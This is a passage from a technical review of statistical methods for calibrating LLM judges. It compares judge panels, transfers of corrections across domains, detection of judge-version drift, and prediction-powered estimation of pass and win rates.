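A cross-entropy of 0.006 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.994 on the right answer, which is implausibly high for these judges. On JudgeBench, the majority vote was right on 70.4% of the pairs, and accuracy rose to 100% after beta calibration that used only the share of judges voting for a response. Many pairs have nearly the same vote share, so no smooth curve based on that share could separate the pairs the majority got right from those it got wrong.

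It could do so if nearly all the labels had the same code. If the data list the better response first in every pair, the correct label is always 1. A correction can then learn to predict 1 regardless of the votes. Li doesn't describe the labels this way, so this is an inference, but several other results support it:

- Isotonic regression, beta calibration without a penalty, and a regression on all the votes each scored 0.001 on every benchmark. That is exactly the loss from giving every right answer a probability of 0.999, the highest the study allowed. Li says these methods memorised the fitting half, but memorising it wouldn't produce near-perfect predictions on the other half.
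- Platt scaling often left the scores completely unchanged. A program might do this if it skips the fit when it finds only one kind of label.
- Li reports a sharp improvement between 20 and 30 labels. With 20 labels, beta calibration and temperature scaling had identical losses to three decimal places on all four benchmarks, which suggests that the program switched methods at some minimum number of labels.

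Li also replaced the labels with random ones, and the cross-entropy rose to between 0.70 and 0.75. This check can't rule out the problem, because a correction that ignores the votes would also score about 0.69 on random labels.

The full panel's small advantage may therefore reflect how easily the penalised curve reaches 1 from each set of raw scores. An analyst can avoid this problem by randomising which response comes first in the data, and can detect it by comparing the correction with a constant prediction.

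Zhu and colleagues included every pair in both orders, so exactly half of their labels were 1. Their selected combinations of up to seven judges had a cross-entropy of 0.101 and an accuracy of 97% on RewardBench, and a cross-entropy of 0.557 and an accuracy of 72% on LLMBar. The judges were different from Li's, but these losses are much more consistent with the accuracies than Li's were.

### What seven judges add to one

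Zhu and colleagues compared pattern tables with simpler ways of combining judges on four datasets. RewardBench and LLMBar have benchmark answers, SummEval has human ratings of coherence, and Arena100K has votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena. Six of the seven judges were open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the other was DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The next table gives mean squared errors with the largest fitting sets, which had 300 to 800 labels. For the three pairwise datasets, the mean squared error is the Brier score, and always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. The pattern tables pull each estimated rate slightly toward the overall average and use that average for patterns absent from the fitting set.

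| Prediction | RewardBench | LLMBar | SummEval | Arena100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge, corrected | 0.032 | 0.219 | 0.045 | 0.234 |
| Average of all seven | 0.022 | 0.245 | 0.047 | 0.231 |
| All seven, weighted by accuracy | 0.021 | 0.195 | 0.050 | 0.229 |
| Linear regression on all seven | 0.023 | 0.184 | 0.043 | 0.231 |
| Pattern table, all seven | 0.028 | 0.211 | 0.059 | 0.245 |
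| Pattern table, chosen number of judges | 0.025 | 0.203 | 0.045 | 0.233 |

Combining judges clearly helped on the two benchmarks, but on the two datasets with human ratings or votes, seven judges were barely better than one. It therefore makes sense to test a single corrected judge before paying for a panel. Weighting the judges equally worked badly on LLMBar, which includes pairs designed to mislead judges, and learning the weights fixed most of the problem.

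The simple combinations beat the pattern tables in 16 cases across all four datasets and 20 sizes of fitting set. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 11 of these cases, none of them on Arena100K, where the table was slightly ahead at three of the four sizes. The intervals come from 30 random splits of the same items, so they probably understate the uncertainty about new data.

Pattern tables did perform best on artificial data with strong interactions. In one test, the label depended on whether the number of yes votes from six judges was odd or even, so changing any one vote reversed the label. The table's error fell from 0.224 with 16 fitting labels to 0.061 with 512, when the fitting labels covered every pattern in the test set. Real judges showed no sign of such strong interactions. Adding a regression term for every pair of judges didn't reduce the error on any of the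 four datasets. Even the best pattern table, selected using the test set results, had no meaningful advantage over the best simple combination.

These results also explain why Li recommends keeping every judge while Zhu and colleagues often find that a smaller panel works better. Each extra judge in a pattern table divides the labels among more patterns, so the best tables used only two to four judges on average. A simple combination adds only one weight per judge, and using all seven judges worked as well as choosing a subset (0.186 either way on LLMBar, for example). Keeping every judge is therefore reasonable for a simple combination of seven judges with a few hundred labels, but this doesn't justify fitting separate weights for 100 judges with 50 labels.

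### Counting all the labels

Zhu and colleagues divide the labels into three sets before testing: one for ranking the judges, one for fitting the combinations, and a validation set for choosing the method and the number of judges. Their smallest fitting set, on LLMBar, had 20 labels, but they also used 100 labels for ranking and 100 for validation, for a total of 220. Because each pair appears in both orders, those 220 labels cover only about 110 different comparisons.

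They suggest splitting the labels 1:2:1 between ranking, fitting and validation, but the results hardly changed across the four ratios they tried. An analyst who uses a simple combination of all the judges doesn't have to rank them first, and can use the ranking labels for fitting instead.

Zhu and colleagues also tested using only 16 or 64 labels in total, not counting those used for the final test. They compared a fixed default (weighting judges by accuracy for pairs, linear regression for ratings) with choosing the method and judges by cross-validation. The default was better on all four datasets with 64 labels. With 16, however, it did worse than always answering 0.5 on LLMBar (scoring 0.260) and Arena100K (0.267).

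With a few dozen labels, the safest way to combine judges is to average their logits and apply Platt scaling with a sensible prior. This takes two parameters for any number of judges. With more labels, the analyst can estimate a separate weight for each judge, using a penalty that pulls the weights toward each other. The result then stays close to a plain average unless the labels support weighting some judges more heavily. Averaging logits instead of votes also keeps the information in the judges' probabilities, which Zhu and colleagues' combinations didn't use.

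### Ranking models with DIAL

A small set of human labels goes further when the aim is to rank models rather than predict ratings of single responses. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by combining many judge comparisons with a small number of human ones. It gives each model i a score sᵢ and sets the probability that people prefer model i's response to model j's at σ(sᵢ − sⱼ). For each judge, it also estimates a separate set of scores and a constant preference for the response shown first or second.

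Ranking 20 models from human comparisons alone means estimating 19 free scores, because only the differences between scores matter. With n human comparisons, this adds about 19/(2n) nats to the expected loss. DIAL can instead take the relative scores from the judges' consensus and use human comparisons only to estimate how far apart the models should be. That requires one parameter and adds about 1/(2n) nats. With 100 human comparisons, the added loss is about 0.095 nats using human comparisons alone and 0.005 nats using the judges' consensus.

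If the judges' consensus differs from human preferences, relying on it adds an error Δ that no number of human comparisons removes. The consensus is still the better choice as long as

nΔ < (19 − 1)/2 = 9

For a Δ of 0.02 nats, that means up to about 450 human comparisons. An adaptive version of DIAL fits both kinds of data together. It chooses the judges' weight by estimating how well the model fitted with each weight would predict a held-out human comparison.

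Cai and colleagues tested DIAL with 21 judges on three datasets, the largest with 20 models from Chatbot Arena. Both versions of DIAL ranked the models well with few human comparisons. The model based only on human data needed 800 comparisons to have a finite solution in every random split. When judge comparisons were scarce, the adaptive version kept improving as human comparisons were added, while the version tied to the judges' consensus hardly changed. Six small open judges did nearly as well as all 21 on two of the three datasets, which fits the evidence that judges share many of their errors.

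The consensus can also fail for part of the data. When Cai and colleagues used all the available human labels, a statistical test rejected the overall consensus for non-English prompts in every split where they could run the test. Recomputing the consensus from the judges' verdicts on non-English prompts alone removed the conflict and improved the ranking. Detecting the problem required human labels, but recomputing the consensus did not.

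DIAL leaves out ties and "both bad" votes, which made up 30% of the human labels from Chatbot Arena. Like SLMEval, it also gives all of a model's responses the same score, so an analyst can't use it to find the responses people would reject.

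## Using a correction on a different task, judge or set of responses

Labels are expensive, but reusing a correction on another task, on a new model's responses, or after a provider has replaced the judge can make the judge's probabilities worse than they were without it. Even 16 labels from the new setting usually work better than a reused correction.

### What a correction depends on

A correction estimates how often people approve items that received a given score, which depends on the mix of items as well as the judge. Suppose a judge gives a score of 0.9 to 80% of good responses and 20% of bad ones. If half of all responses are good, people will approve 80% of those that score 0.9, so the score should be corrected to 0.80. If only a fifth are good, people will approve 50%, so a 0.9 from the same judge should be corrected to 0.50.

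The judge's errors can also change. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that this can happen even if the prompts stay the same, because a new model may write in a style that the judge scores higher than people do. Changing the judge's instructions can have the same effect. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall essay score instead of five separate ones, the judges' average scores for the same essays shifted by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, rising for some judges and falling for others.

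### An audit of 1,176 transfers

Afrin and Shihab tested how well corrections carry over between eight domains of 40 items each: mathematics, general knowledge, reading comprehension, two sets of yes-or-no questions, dialogue summaries, programming and common misconceptions. A small language model answered the items, and automatic checks, such as running the code it wrote, determined whether each answer was correct. For summaries and misconceptions, the checks measured overlap with a reference text, and another small model judged borderline cases. The results therefore show how well corrections predict correctness, not human ratings.

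In each domain, 24 items were used to fit a correction for other domains. When a correction from another domain was applied to that domain, the same 24 items were the test set, and the other 16 provided labels for a local correction. Testing eight small judges on 56 ordered pairs of domains gave 448 transfers. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters added 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56. Repeating the test of the eight small judges on a second model's answers added 448, for a total of 1,176 transfers across thirteen judges.

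The table covers the eight small judges. A transfer counts as worse if the correction raised the Brier score.

| Correction | Labels used for fitting | Average change in Brier score | Made worse | Made worse, second model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from one other domain | −0.052 | 34% | 24% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from one other domain | −0.147 | 13% | 8% |
| Temperature scaling | 168 from all seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% | 9% |
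| Platt scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% | 11% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% | 5% |

The difference between 34% and 9% reflects both the source of the labels and the choice of formula. Using labels from the new domain reduced the share of harmful transfers from 34% to 12% for Platt scaling, but only from 13% to 9% for temperature scaling. The choice of formula therefore mattered about as much as the source of the labels.

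Temperature scaling carries over better because its one parameter describes only how overconfident the judge is. Platt scaling's intercept also reflects how often answers were right in the old domain. A fifth of the Platt corrections taken from another domain had a slope close to zero, so they gave nearly every answer the same probability. If that probability is 0.9 and only 20% of answers in the new domain are right, the Brier score is 0.65, far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Beta calibration and isotonic regression, which are more flexible, did about as much harm as Platt scaling.

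These percentages are uncertain because there are so few judges and domains. The 95% intervals are 18% to 48% for borrowed Platt scaling and 0% to 24% for temperature scaling on 16 new labels. The temperature scaling percentage never exceeded 16% when Afrin and Shihab repeated the analysis with ten random splits.

The best correction lowered these judges' average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Most of the gain could therefore have come from moving overconfident scores toward 0.5. Afrin and Shihab give no result for a constant prediction based on the 16 labels, so it is unclear whether the judges' scores added anything.

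### Stronger judges have more to lose

Borrowed corrections did more harm to the stronger judges.

| Judges | Raw Brier score | Change with Platt scaling from another domain | Change with Platt scaling on 16 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small judges | 0.414 | −0.052 | −0.136 |
| Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.299 | +0.018 | −0.118 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | +0.052 | −0.052 |

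Platt scaling fitted on another domain made 55% of transfers worse for the four larger open judges. A badly overconfident judge can benefit from softer scores, even when the correction comes from the wrong domain. A better judge benefits less, so errors from the other domain are more likely to outweigh the benefit. Afrin and Shihab call the trend "suggestive, not established", since only one of the judges was a large commercial model. Platt scaling fitted on 16 new labels made none of that model's transfers worse.

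### Moving a mapping between similar tasks

A correction can work on a new task that closely resembles the old one. Van den Burg and colleagues learned their table, which maps judge labels to human labels, from coherence ratings of GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning on one set of questions. They then applied it to coherence ratings of GPT-3's reasoning on three other sets of questions. The rating scale was the same throughout. The next table gives accuracy averaged over those three sets.

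| Judge | Raw | Borrowed mapping | Mapping learned on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3 Sonnet | 72.3% | 76.0% | 75.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.5% | 65.2% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 68.3% | 75.4% | 76.0% |

The mapping learned on a different task beat the raw judge in all nine combinations of judge and question set. Van den Burg and colleagues describe it as only slightly worse than a mapping learned on the same task. That is true for Claude and Llama, but with Mixtral it was 9 to 11 percentage points worse on each set.

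The last column is nearly the same for all three judges. This can happen when a mapping gives almost every item the most common human rating. The borrowed mapping may have worked partly because the same rating was common in every set. If so, it would probably fail on a task with a different mix of good and bad responses.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

An analyst usually has the judge's scores for many unlabelled items from the new task, but Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration from these scores and the old labels alone.

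The proof compares two worlds in which every new item looks the same and gets the same score. In one world, 25% of the answers are correct, and in the other, 75%. The analyst sees identical data in both worlds, so any method has to return the same probability q in both. Its calibration error is |q − 0.25| in one and |q − 0.75| in the other. The larger of these is at least 0.25, and it equals 0.25 only when q = 0.5.

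With 16 labels from the new task, the majority would indicate the right world about 98% of the time. Without any labels, the analyst has to assume something about how the new task relates to the old one.

### Importance weighting

One such assumption is that people would judge any given item in the same way in both settings, and only the mix of items has changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The analyst can then give each old item x a weight

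w(x) = (frequency of x in the new setting) / (frequency of x in the old setting)

and fit the correction by minimising the weighted loss. If 80 of 100 old questions are short and 20 are long, but the new task has equal numbers of each, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for short questions and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for long ones. With exact weights, the weighted average loss on the old items equals the expected loss on the new task.

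Reweighting the old data also requires it to include every type of item that occurs in the new task. For example, no weighting of mathematics problems will make them resemble dialogues. Most of Afrin and Shihab's domains did not meet this condition. They estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell old questions from new ones by their words, and it usually separated the two perfectly. The weights were almost equal, and weighted Platt scaling had the same average Brier score as ordinary Platt scaling, 0.362.

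On artificial data designed so that weighting should help, the same program lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the true weights did. The failure on real domains therefore came from a lack of overlap in the questions' words, and is not evidence that the relation between questions and correct answers had changed.

A common check on the weights would have missed the problem. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is low when a few items carry most of the weight. In the typical transfer it was 23.9 out of 24, but only because the weights were nearly equal. Landesberg and Narayan found something similar when they reweighted one model's responses to estimate the quality of another's. After they stabilised the weights, the effective sample size was above 80%, but the method ranked only 47% of pairs of models correctly. The first model had rarely written responses typical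 of the others. Generating new responses and correcting the judge's scores for them ranked 94% of pairs correctly. GPT-5 provided the reference scores in these tests, so the results do not measure agreement with people.

Another approach assumes that only the share of correct answers has changed, and that the judge scores correct and incorrect answers as before. Afrin and Shihab estimated the new share from the unlabelled scores and adjusted the Platt correction to match. The adjusted scores were worse than the raw scores in 49% of transfers, and in 59% on the second model's answers.

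### The accuracy gap and the mean residual

A difference in accuracy between two domains, such as 80% of answers right in one and 50% in the other, is a weak sign that a correction fitted in the first will fail in the second. The correlation between this difference and the change in Brier score under Platt scaling fitted in another domain was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. On both sets of answers, the raw judge's Brier score on the 16 new labels better predicted the corrected judge's loss.

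A large gap in accuracy between the two domains does no harm if the judge's corrected scores fall along with the accuracy. Calibration can also fail completely when the gap is zero. Suppose a judge gives half of all answers a score of 0.25 and half a score of 0.75, and these scores are perfectly calibrated in the old domain. In the new domain, 75% of the low-scoring answers and 25% of the high-scoring answers are right. Accuracy is 50% in both domains, so the gap is zero, but the calibration error rises from zero to 0.5.

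Landesberg and Narayan propose a more direct check. For each labelled item in the new setting, the analyst subtracts the corrected prediction from the human label, then tests whether the average difference is zero. They fitted a correction on responses from Llama 3.3 70B. It passed this test for the same model with a new random seed or a different prompt, and for a larger Llama model. For a model told to give unhelpful answers, the predictions were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, and the predictions were 0.065 too high.

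Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each new system. For yes-or-no labels with about 70% approval, the margin of error is roughly ±0.13 with 50 labels and ±0.06 with 200. Fifty labels would therefore reveal the problem with the unhelpful model but could easily miss an error of 0.065. The reversed judge in the example above would also pass this check, because its errors cancel out on average. They suggest checking the differences separately for low and high scores, which would expose the reversed judge but requires more labels.

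Afrin and Shihab derived a formal rule that rejects a borrowed correction only when its calibration error must exceed a chosen limit. The rule detected 13% of the bad transfers with 1,024 labels from each domain, and none with 256 or fewer. An analyst with a few dozen labels from the new task should use them to fit a new correction instead.

### Better probabilities, worse decisions

A correction fitted on other data can improve the average loss and still lead to worse decisions. Afrin and Shihab tested a rule that accepted an answer if its probability was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained at a fixed cost. They report that Platt scaling fitted on the other domains raised the expected cost from 0.507 to 0.728 and reduced the share of answers accepted from 74% to 37%.

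Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to a group of answers, 60% of which are right, and a borrowed correction lowers the score to 0.45. The Brier score improves from 0.33 to 0.26, because 0.45 is closer than 0.9 to the true rate of 0.6. But the rule now abstains on answers that are more often right than wrong.

An increasing correction keeps the answers in the same order, so a new threshold can restore the old decisions. In this example, any threshold of 0.45 or less would accept the group again. An analyst who introduces a correction should therefore choose the threshold again, based on labels from the new task and how serious each type of mistake is.

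### When a provider replaces the judge

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the same essays. Average scores changed by 19 to 133 points out of 1000, with no consistent direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The provider also withdrew access to Sonnet 4, another of the judges, during the study.

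Refitting can remove such a shift with few human labels. A new offset fitted on 100 human-scored essays reduced the spurious drop of 133 points to 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Ten essays were enough for most of the reduction in error. Averaged over all the judges, the typical error on other essays was 191 points without correction, 167 with an offset from 10 essays and 160 with an offset from 100.

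Replacing a judge can change more than its average score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open-weight judges score machine-learning research proposals.

| Replacement | What changed | What an analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Scores rose by about 0.33 standard deviations | Refit the correction |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | The new judge was harsher on weak proposals (by 0.80) and more lenient on strong ones (by 0.43) | Score old items again, then refit |
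| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals got the same score | Change the prompt or the judge |

For Gemma, every formula Zhang and Yang tried for converting old scores into new ones did worse than leaving the old scores unchanged. Refitting the correction on human labels avoids this conversion but requires the new judge's scores for the labelled items. Refitting can't help with Mistral, because nearly all its scores are the same. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation, and the same model still told good code reviews from bad ones.

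The test items should resemble the judge's real work. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, scores fell by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 specially chosen proposals but by 0.73 on a larger, more ordinary set.

Providers may also change a judge model without notice, so a fall in scores could mean either that the judge changed or that the responses got worse. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the two by having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors. Because the anchors never change, only a change in the judge can systematically shift their scores.

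Repeating an ordinary test too often causes false alarms. A test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised an alarm in 75% of Li's simulations in which nothing had changed. Li instead uses a running bet against the hypothesis of no change. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, however often the analyst checks. Detecting small changes takes many anchor scores. When Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method detected the change in 7% of runs with 50 anchors and one anchor score per 20 ordinary items. With 200 anchors and one anchor score per five items, it detected the change in 100% of runs on one dataset and 83% on another.

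An analyst can combine these methods as follows:

1. Label about 100 randomly chosen recent items as anchors. Save the judge's outputs for them, along with the exact prompt, settings and model version.
2. Request a dated model version if the provider offers one. Score at least 20 anchors again on a fixed schedule, and compare each score with the saved one. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but the 19-point change required about 100. Allow for repeated testing, as Li does.
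3. When the provider announces a replacement, run the new judge on all the anchors before the old one disappears.
4. Check that the new judge still uses a range of scores and gives higher ones to the items people preferred. If it doesn't, change the prompt or try another judge.
5. Refit the correction on the anchors, and use cross-validation to compare it with the old correction and the new judge's raw scores. With fewer than about 20 labels, refit only the temperature.
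6. Choose decision thresholds again. Use the new judge to rescore any old items that will appear in the same comparison as new ones.
7. Collect at least 50 human labels on current responses from time to time, and add them to the anchors. The original anchors can't reveal that the responses, or people's standards, have changed.

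## Correcting an average instead of single ratings

An analyst who needs only an average, such as a pass rate or a win rate, does not have to reserve a quarter of the labels for a test set, because the labels that correct the average also determine its confidence interval. How the analyst picks the items to label matters more, as does having labels for every system in the comparison.

### Sensitivity and specificity

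Suppose the judge approves or rejects each response. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good responses (those people approve) that it approves. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of bad responses that it rejects. If people approve a share θ of all responses, the judge approves

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the true rate is 0.50, it approves 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60 of the responses. The formula returns (0.60 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.50.

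Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct this judge's reported rate, which is too high (0.42) when the true rate is 0.20 and too low (0.84) when it is 0.90. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on two systems, it also shrinks the difference between them to 60% of its true size.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to people's. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error. If p is off by 0.02, the corrected rate is off by 0.03 when J is 0.6 and by 0.20 when J is 0.1.

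The formula is also unreliable when the judge rarely flags anything. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 human-labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity 91/94, and the study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. If GPT-5.4 called 5% of some group of pairs similar, the corrected share would be about 2%. But three false positives in 94 pairs are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to almost 5%. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and the formula can't give a positive answer when p = 0.

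In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) reduce this instability by restricting the judge's error rates to plausible ranges computed from the labels. This adds a little bias but lowers the variance. Mean squared error fell by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped items by the judge's confidence.

### Adding the average error

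Another approach doesn't estimate the judge's error rates at all. The analyst makes a prediction f for every item, averages the predictions over all N items, and adds the average error on the m labelled ones:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/m) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

The second sum runs over the labelled items only. Methods of this type differ in their choice of f:

- Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the judge's raw verdict, 1 or 0.
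- PPI++ multiplies the verdict by a weight λ, chosen to minimise the variance. If the verdicts are uninformative, λ is close to 0 and the estimate is just the average human label.
- The efficient-influence-function estimator uses the best available prediction of the human rating from the judge's output, which is an item-level correction of the kind described in earlier sections.

Suppose people approve 50 of 100 labelled responses, and the judge approves 45 of those 50 and 15 of the others. It also approves 620 of 1,000 unlabelled responses. The sensitivity and specificity formula gives (0.62 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.53. PPI takes the judge's approval rate over all 1,100 responses, 0.62, and subtracts 0.10 because the judge approved 60 of the labelled responses and people approved 50. The result is 0.52. The efficient estimator predicts a human approval rate of 45/60 = 0.75 for responses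 the judge approves and 5/40 = 0.125 for those it rejects. These predictions average 0.51 over all the responses, and this estimate needs no correction because their average error on the labelled responses is zero.

The next table shows how precise each method would be for this judge when the true rate is 0.50, with 100 random labels and 1,000 other judged items.

| Method | Average estimate | 95% margin | Human labels needed for the same precision |
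|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 0.60 | ±0.03 | none would reproduce its bias |
| Human labels alone | 0.50 | ±0.10 | 100 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.50 | ±0.14 | 52 |
| PPI | 0.50 | ±0.09 | 128 |
| PPI++ or efficient estimator | 0.50 | ±0.08 | 152 |

The raw judge's interval is the narrowest, but it almost never contains the true θ. The sensitivity and specificity formula does worse than using the human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It ignores the fact that people approved half of a random sample, which is already a direct estimate of θ.

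### What each method assumes about the labelled items

PPI, PPI++ and the efficient estimator require the labelled items to be a random sample of the items being averaged. If the analyst labels some kinds of item more often, the estimate stays valid if each item's probability of being labelled is known and the judge's error on each labelled item is weighted by the inverse of that probability.

The sensitivity and specificity formula allows the labelled set to have a different share of good responses from the new data, provided the judge's error rates on good responses and on bad responses are the same in both sets. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tests this in a simulation with the same judge and a true rate of 0.50. If people approve only 25% of the labelled responses, the judge overstates the rate by 20 points on the labelled set but by 10 points on the new data, so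 PPI returns 0.40, while the formula still returns 0.50.

This also lets the analyst choose how many good and bad responses to label. The paper suggests labelling about ten of each as a pilot, then labelling more of whichever type adds more to the uncertainty. Selecting items by the judge's verdict, such as labelling mostly rejections to find bad responses, would distort both error rates.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing one set of error rates for every system can fail badly. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

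| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | |
| Raw judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made a wrong answer much worse. PPI++ identified the better system, but its interval missed the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference in J between them, before trusting any correction. This check requires labels from every system, which removes much of the reduction in labeling that sharing was meant to provide.

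### When the corrected judge beats human labels alone

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also shows when the sensitivity and specificity formula gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels would without a judge. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 0.854, even with unlimited judged items. If both are 0.9, the true rate must also lie between 0.17 and 0.83.

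None of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the condition when estimating the win rate of an older model, Alpaca-13B, on Chatbot Arena. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met it for GPT-4's win rate. The Chatbot Arena result reflects the formula more than the judges, since PPI++ is at least as precise as the human labels alone when the items to label are chosen at random and the sample is reasonably large.

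With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and labels for a random 10% of the comparisons, the formula's 95% intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of 100 random splits. The intervals were wide, however, spanning 0.18 to 0.27.

Correcting the win rates didn't always improve the ranking of the six models. Gemini 3 Flash's raw verdicts never reproduced the human ranking exactly, but its corrected win rates did in 37% of the splits. For GPT-4.1, correction lowered the share of exact matches from 86% to 46%. Using the same pair of error rates for every model would have left their order unchanged, so the drop must have come from noise in the separate estimates for each model. With 40% of the comparisons used as labels, correction raised the share of exact matches from 61% to 75%.

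### One thousand splits of Chatbot Arena

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that, in large samples, PPI has lower variance than the sensitivity and specificity formula for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. For yes-or-no ratings, they also prove that PPI++ with the best λ, the efficient estimator and maximum likelihood are equally precise, and that no standard method is more precise.

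The researchers then estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 human votes. In each of 1,000 random splits, they used 10% of the votes as labels and computed 90% intervals.

| Method | Share of intervals containing the true win rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | from 0% to nearly 100% | not comparable |
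| Sensitivity and specificity | 100% | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| PPI | slightly above 90% | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++, efficient estimator, maximum likelihood | close to 90% | 0.27 to 0.30 |

The raw judge's intervals never contained the true rate in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. The sensitivity and specificity intervals always contained it, but an interval covering more than three quarters of the possible range gives almost no information about that rate.

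The best methods were about three times as precise as the formula, but this doesn't show that the judges reduced the number of human labels needed. The 41 to 49 human votes alone would give a standard 90% interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, no wider than those in the last row. Both judges were weak on these comparisons, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46.

### Better predictions narrow the interval

When the judge has rated far more items than humans have labeled, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(V/m), where m is the number of human labels and V is the variance of y − f, the difference between the human label and the judge's prediction on a single item. If the predictions are calibrated, V is their Brier score.

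In the first section's example, people approved 70% of responses and the raw judge scored every response 0.95. Replacing 0.95 with 0.70 improves the Brier score but removes only the average error, which the method already subtracts. The variance of the errors stays at 0.21, so 100 labels give a margin of ±0.090 with either score. Adding the citation feature lowers the variance to 0.15 and the margin to ±0.075, which would otherwise take 142 labels. An item-level correction therefore narrows the interval only when it makes the errors less variable, for instance by adding information.

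The shape of the correction can also affect the width of the interval. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that perfectly sorts responses into three classes, numbered 1 to 3, whose average quality is 1, 2 and some higher number. When the third class was far better than the others, predicting quality separately for each class gave narrower intervals than fitting a straight line. A flexible correction should predict each labelled item from a fit to the other labelled items, as in cross-validation. Otherwise, its errors will look too small and the interval will be too narrow.

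Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally precise without a judge:

m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. From simulations, Arawjo concludes that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using when ρ² is below 0.2. At 0.4, each human label is worth about 1.5 labels without the judge. Arawjo also recommends labeling at least 30 randomly chosen outputs from each system, and using a separate set of labels to adjust the judge's prompt.

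Many judges fall short of that threshold on human preferences. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human votes between chatbots. If its mistakes were symmetric and the votes evenly split, ρ² would be 0.13, and 100 labels combined with the judge's ratings would give at most the precision of 116 labels alone. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove more generally that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the labels. The savings they measured in practice were even smaller.

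The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, significance tests on raw scores produced the most false positives when agreement between judge and people was 0.80 to 0.90, a level often described as almost perfect. This is probably because a precise judge's scores have too little noise to mask a small bias. Perfect agreement on 30 labels is also risky, because PPI then treats the judge as flawless, even though its true error rate could be as high as 10%.

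### A correct average with unreliable ratings

Suppose the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 evaluates a system whose responses people approve 10% of the time. The judge approves 36% of the responses, and the formula correctly returns 10%. But people approve only a quarter of the responses the judge approves, so three out of four of its approvals are wrong.

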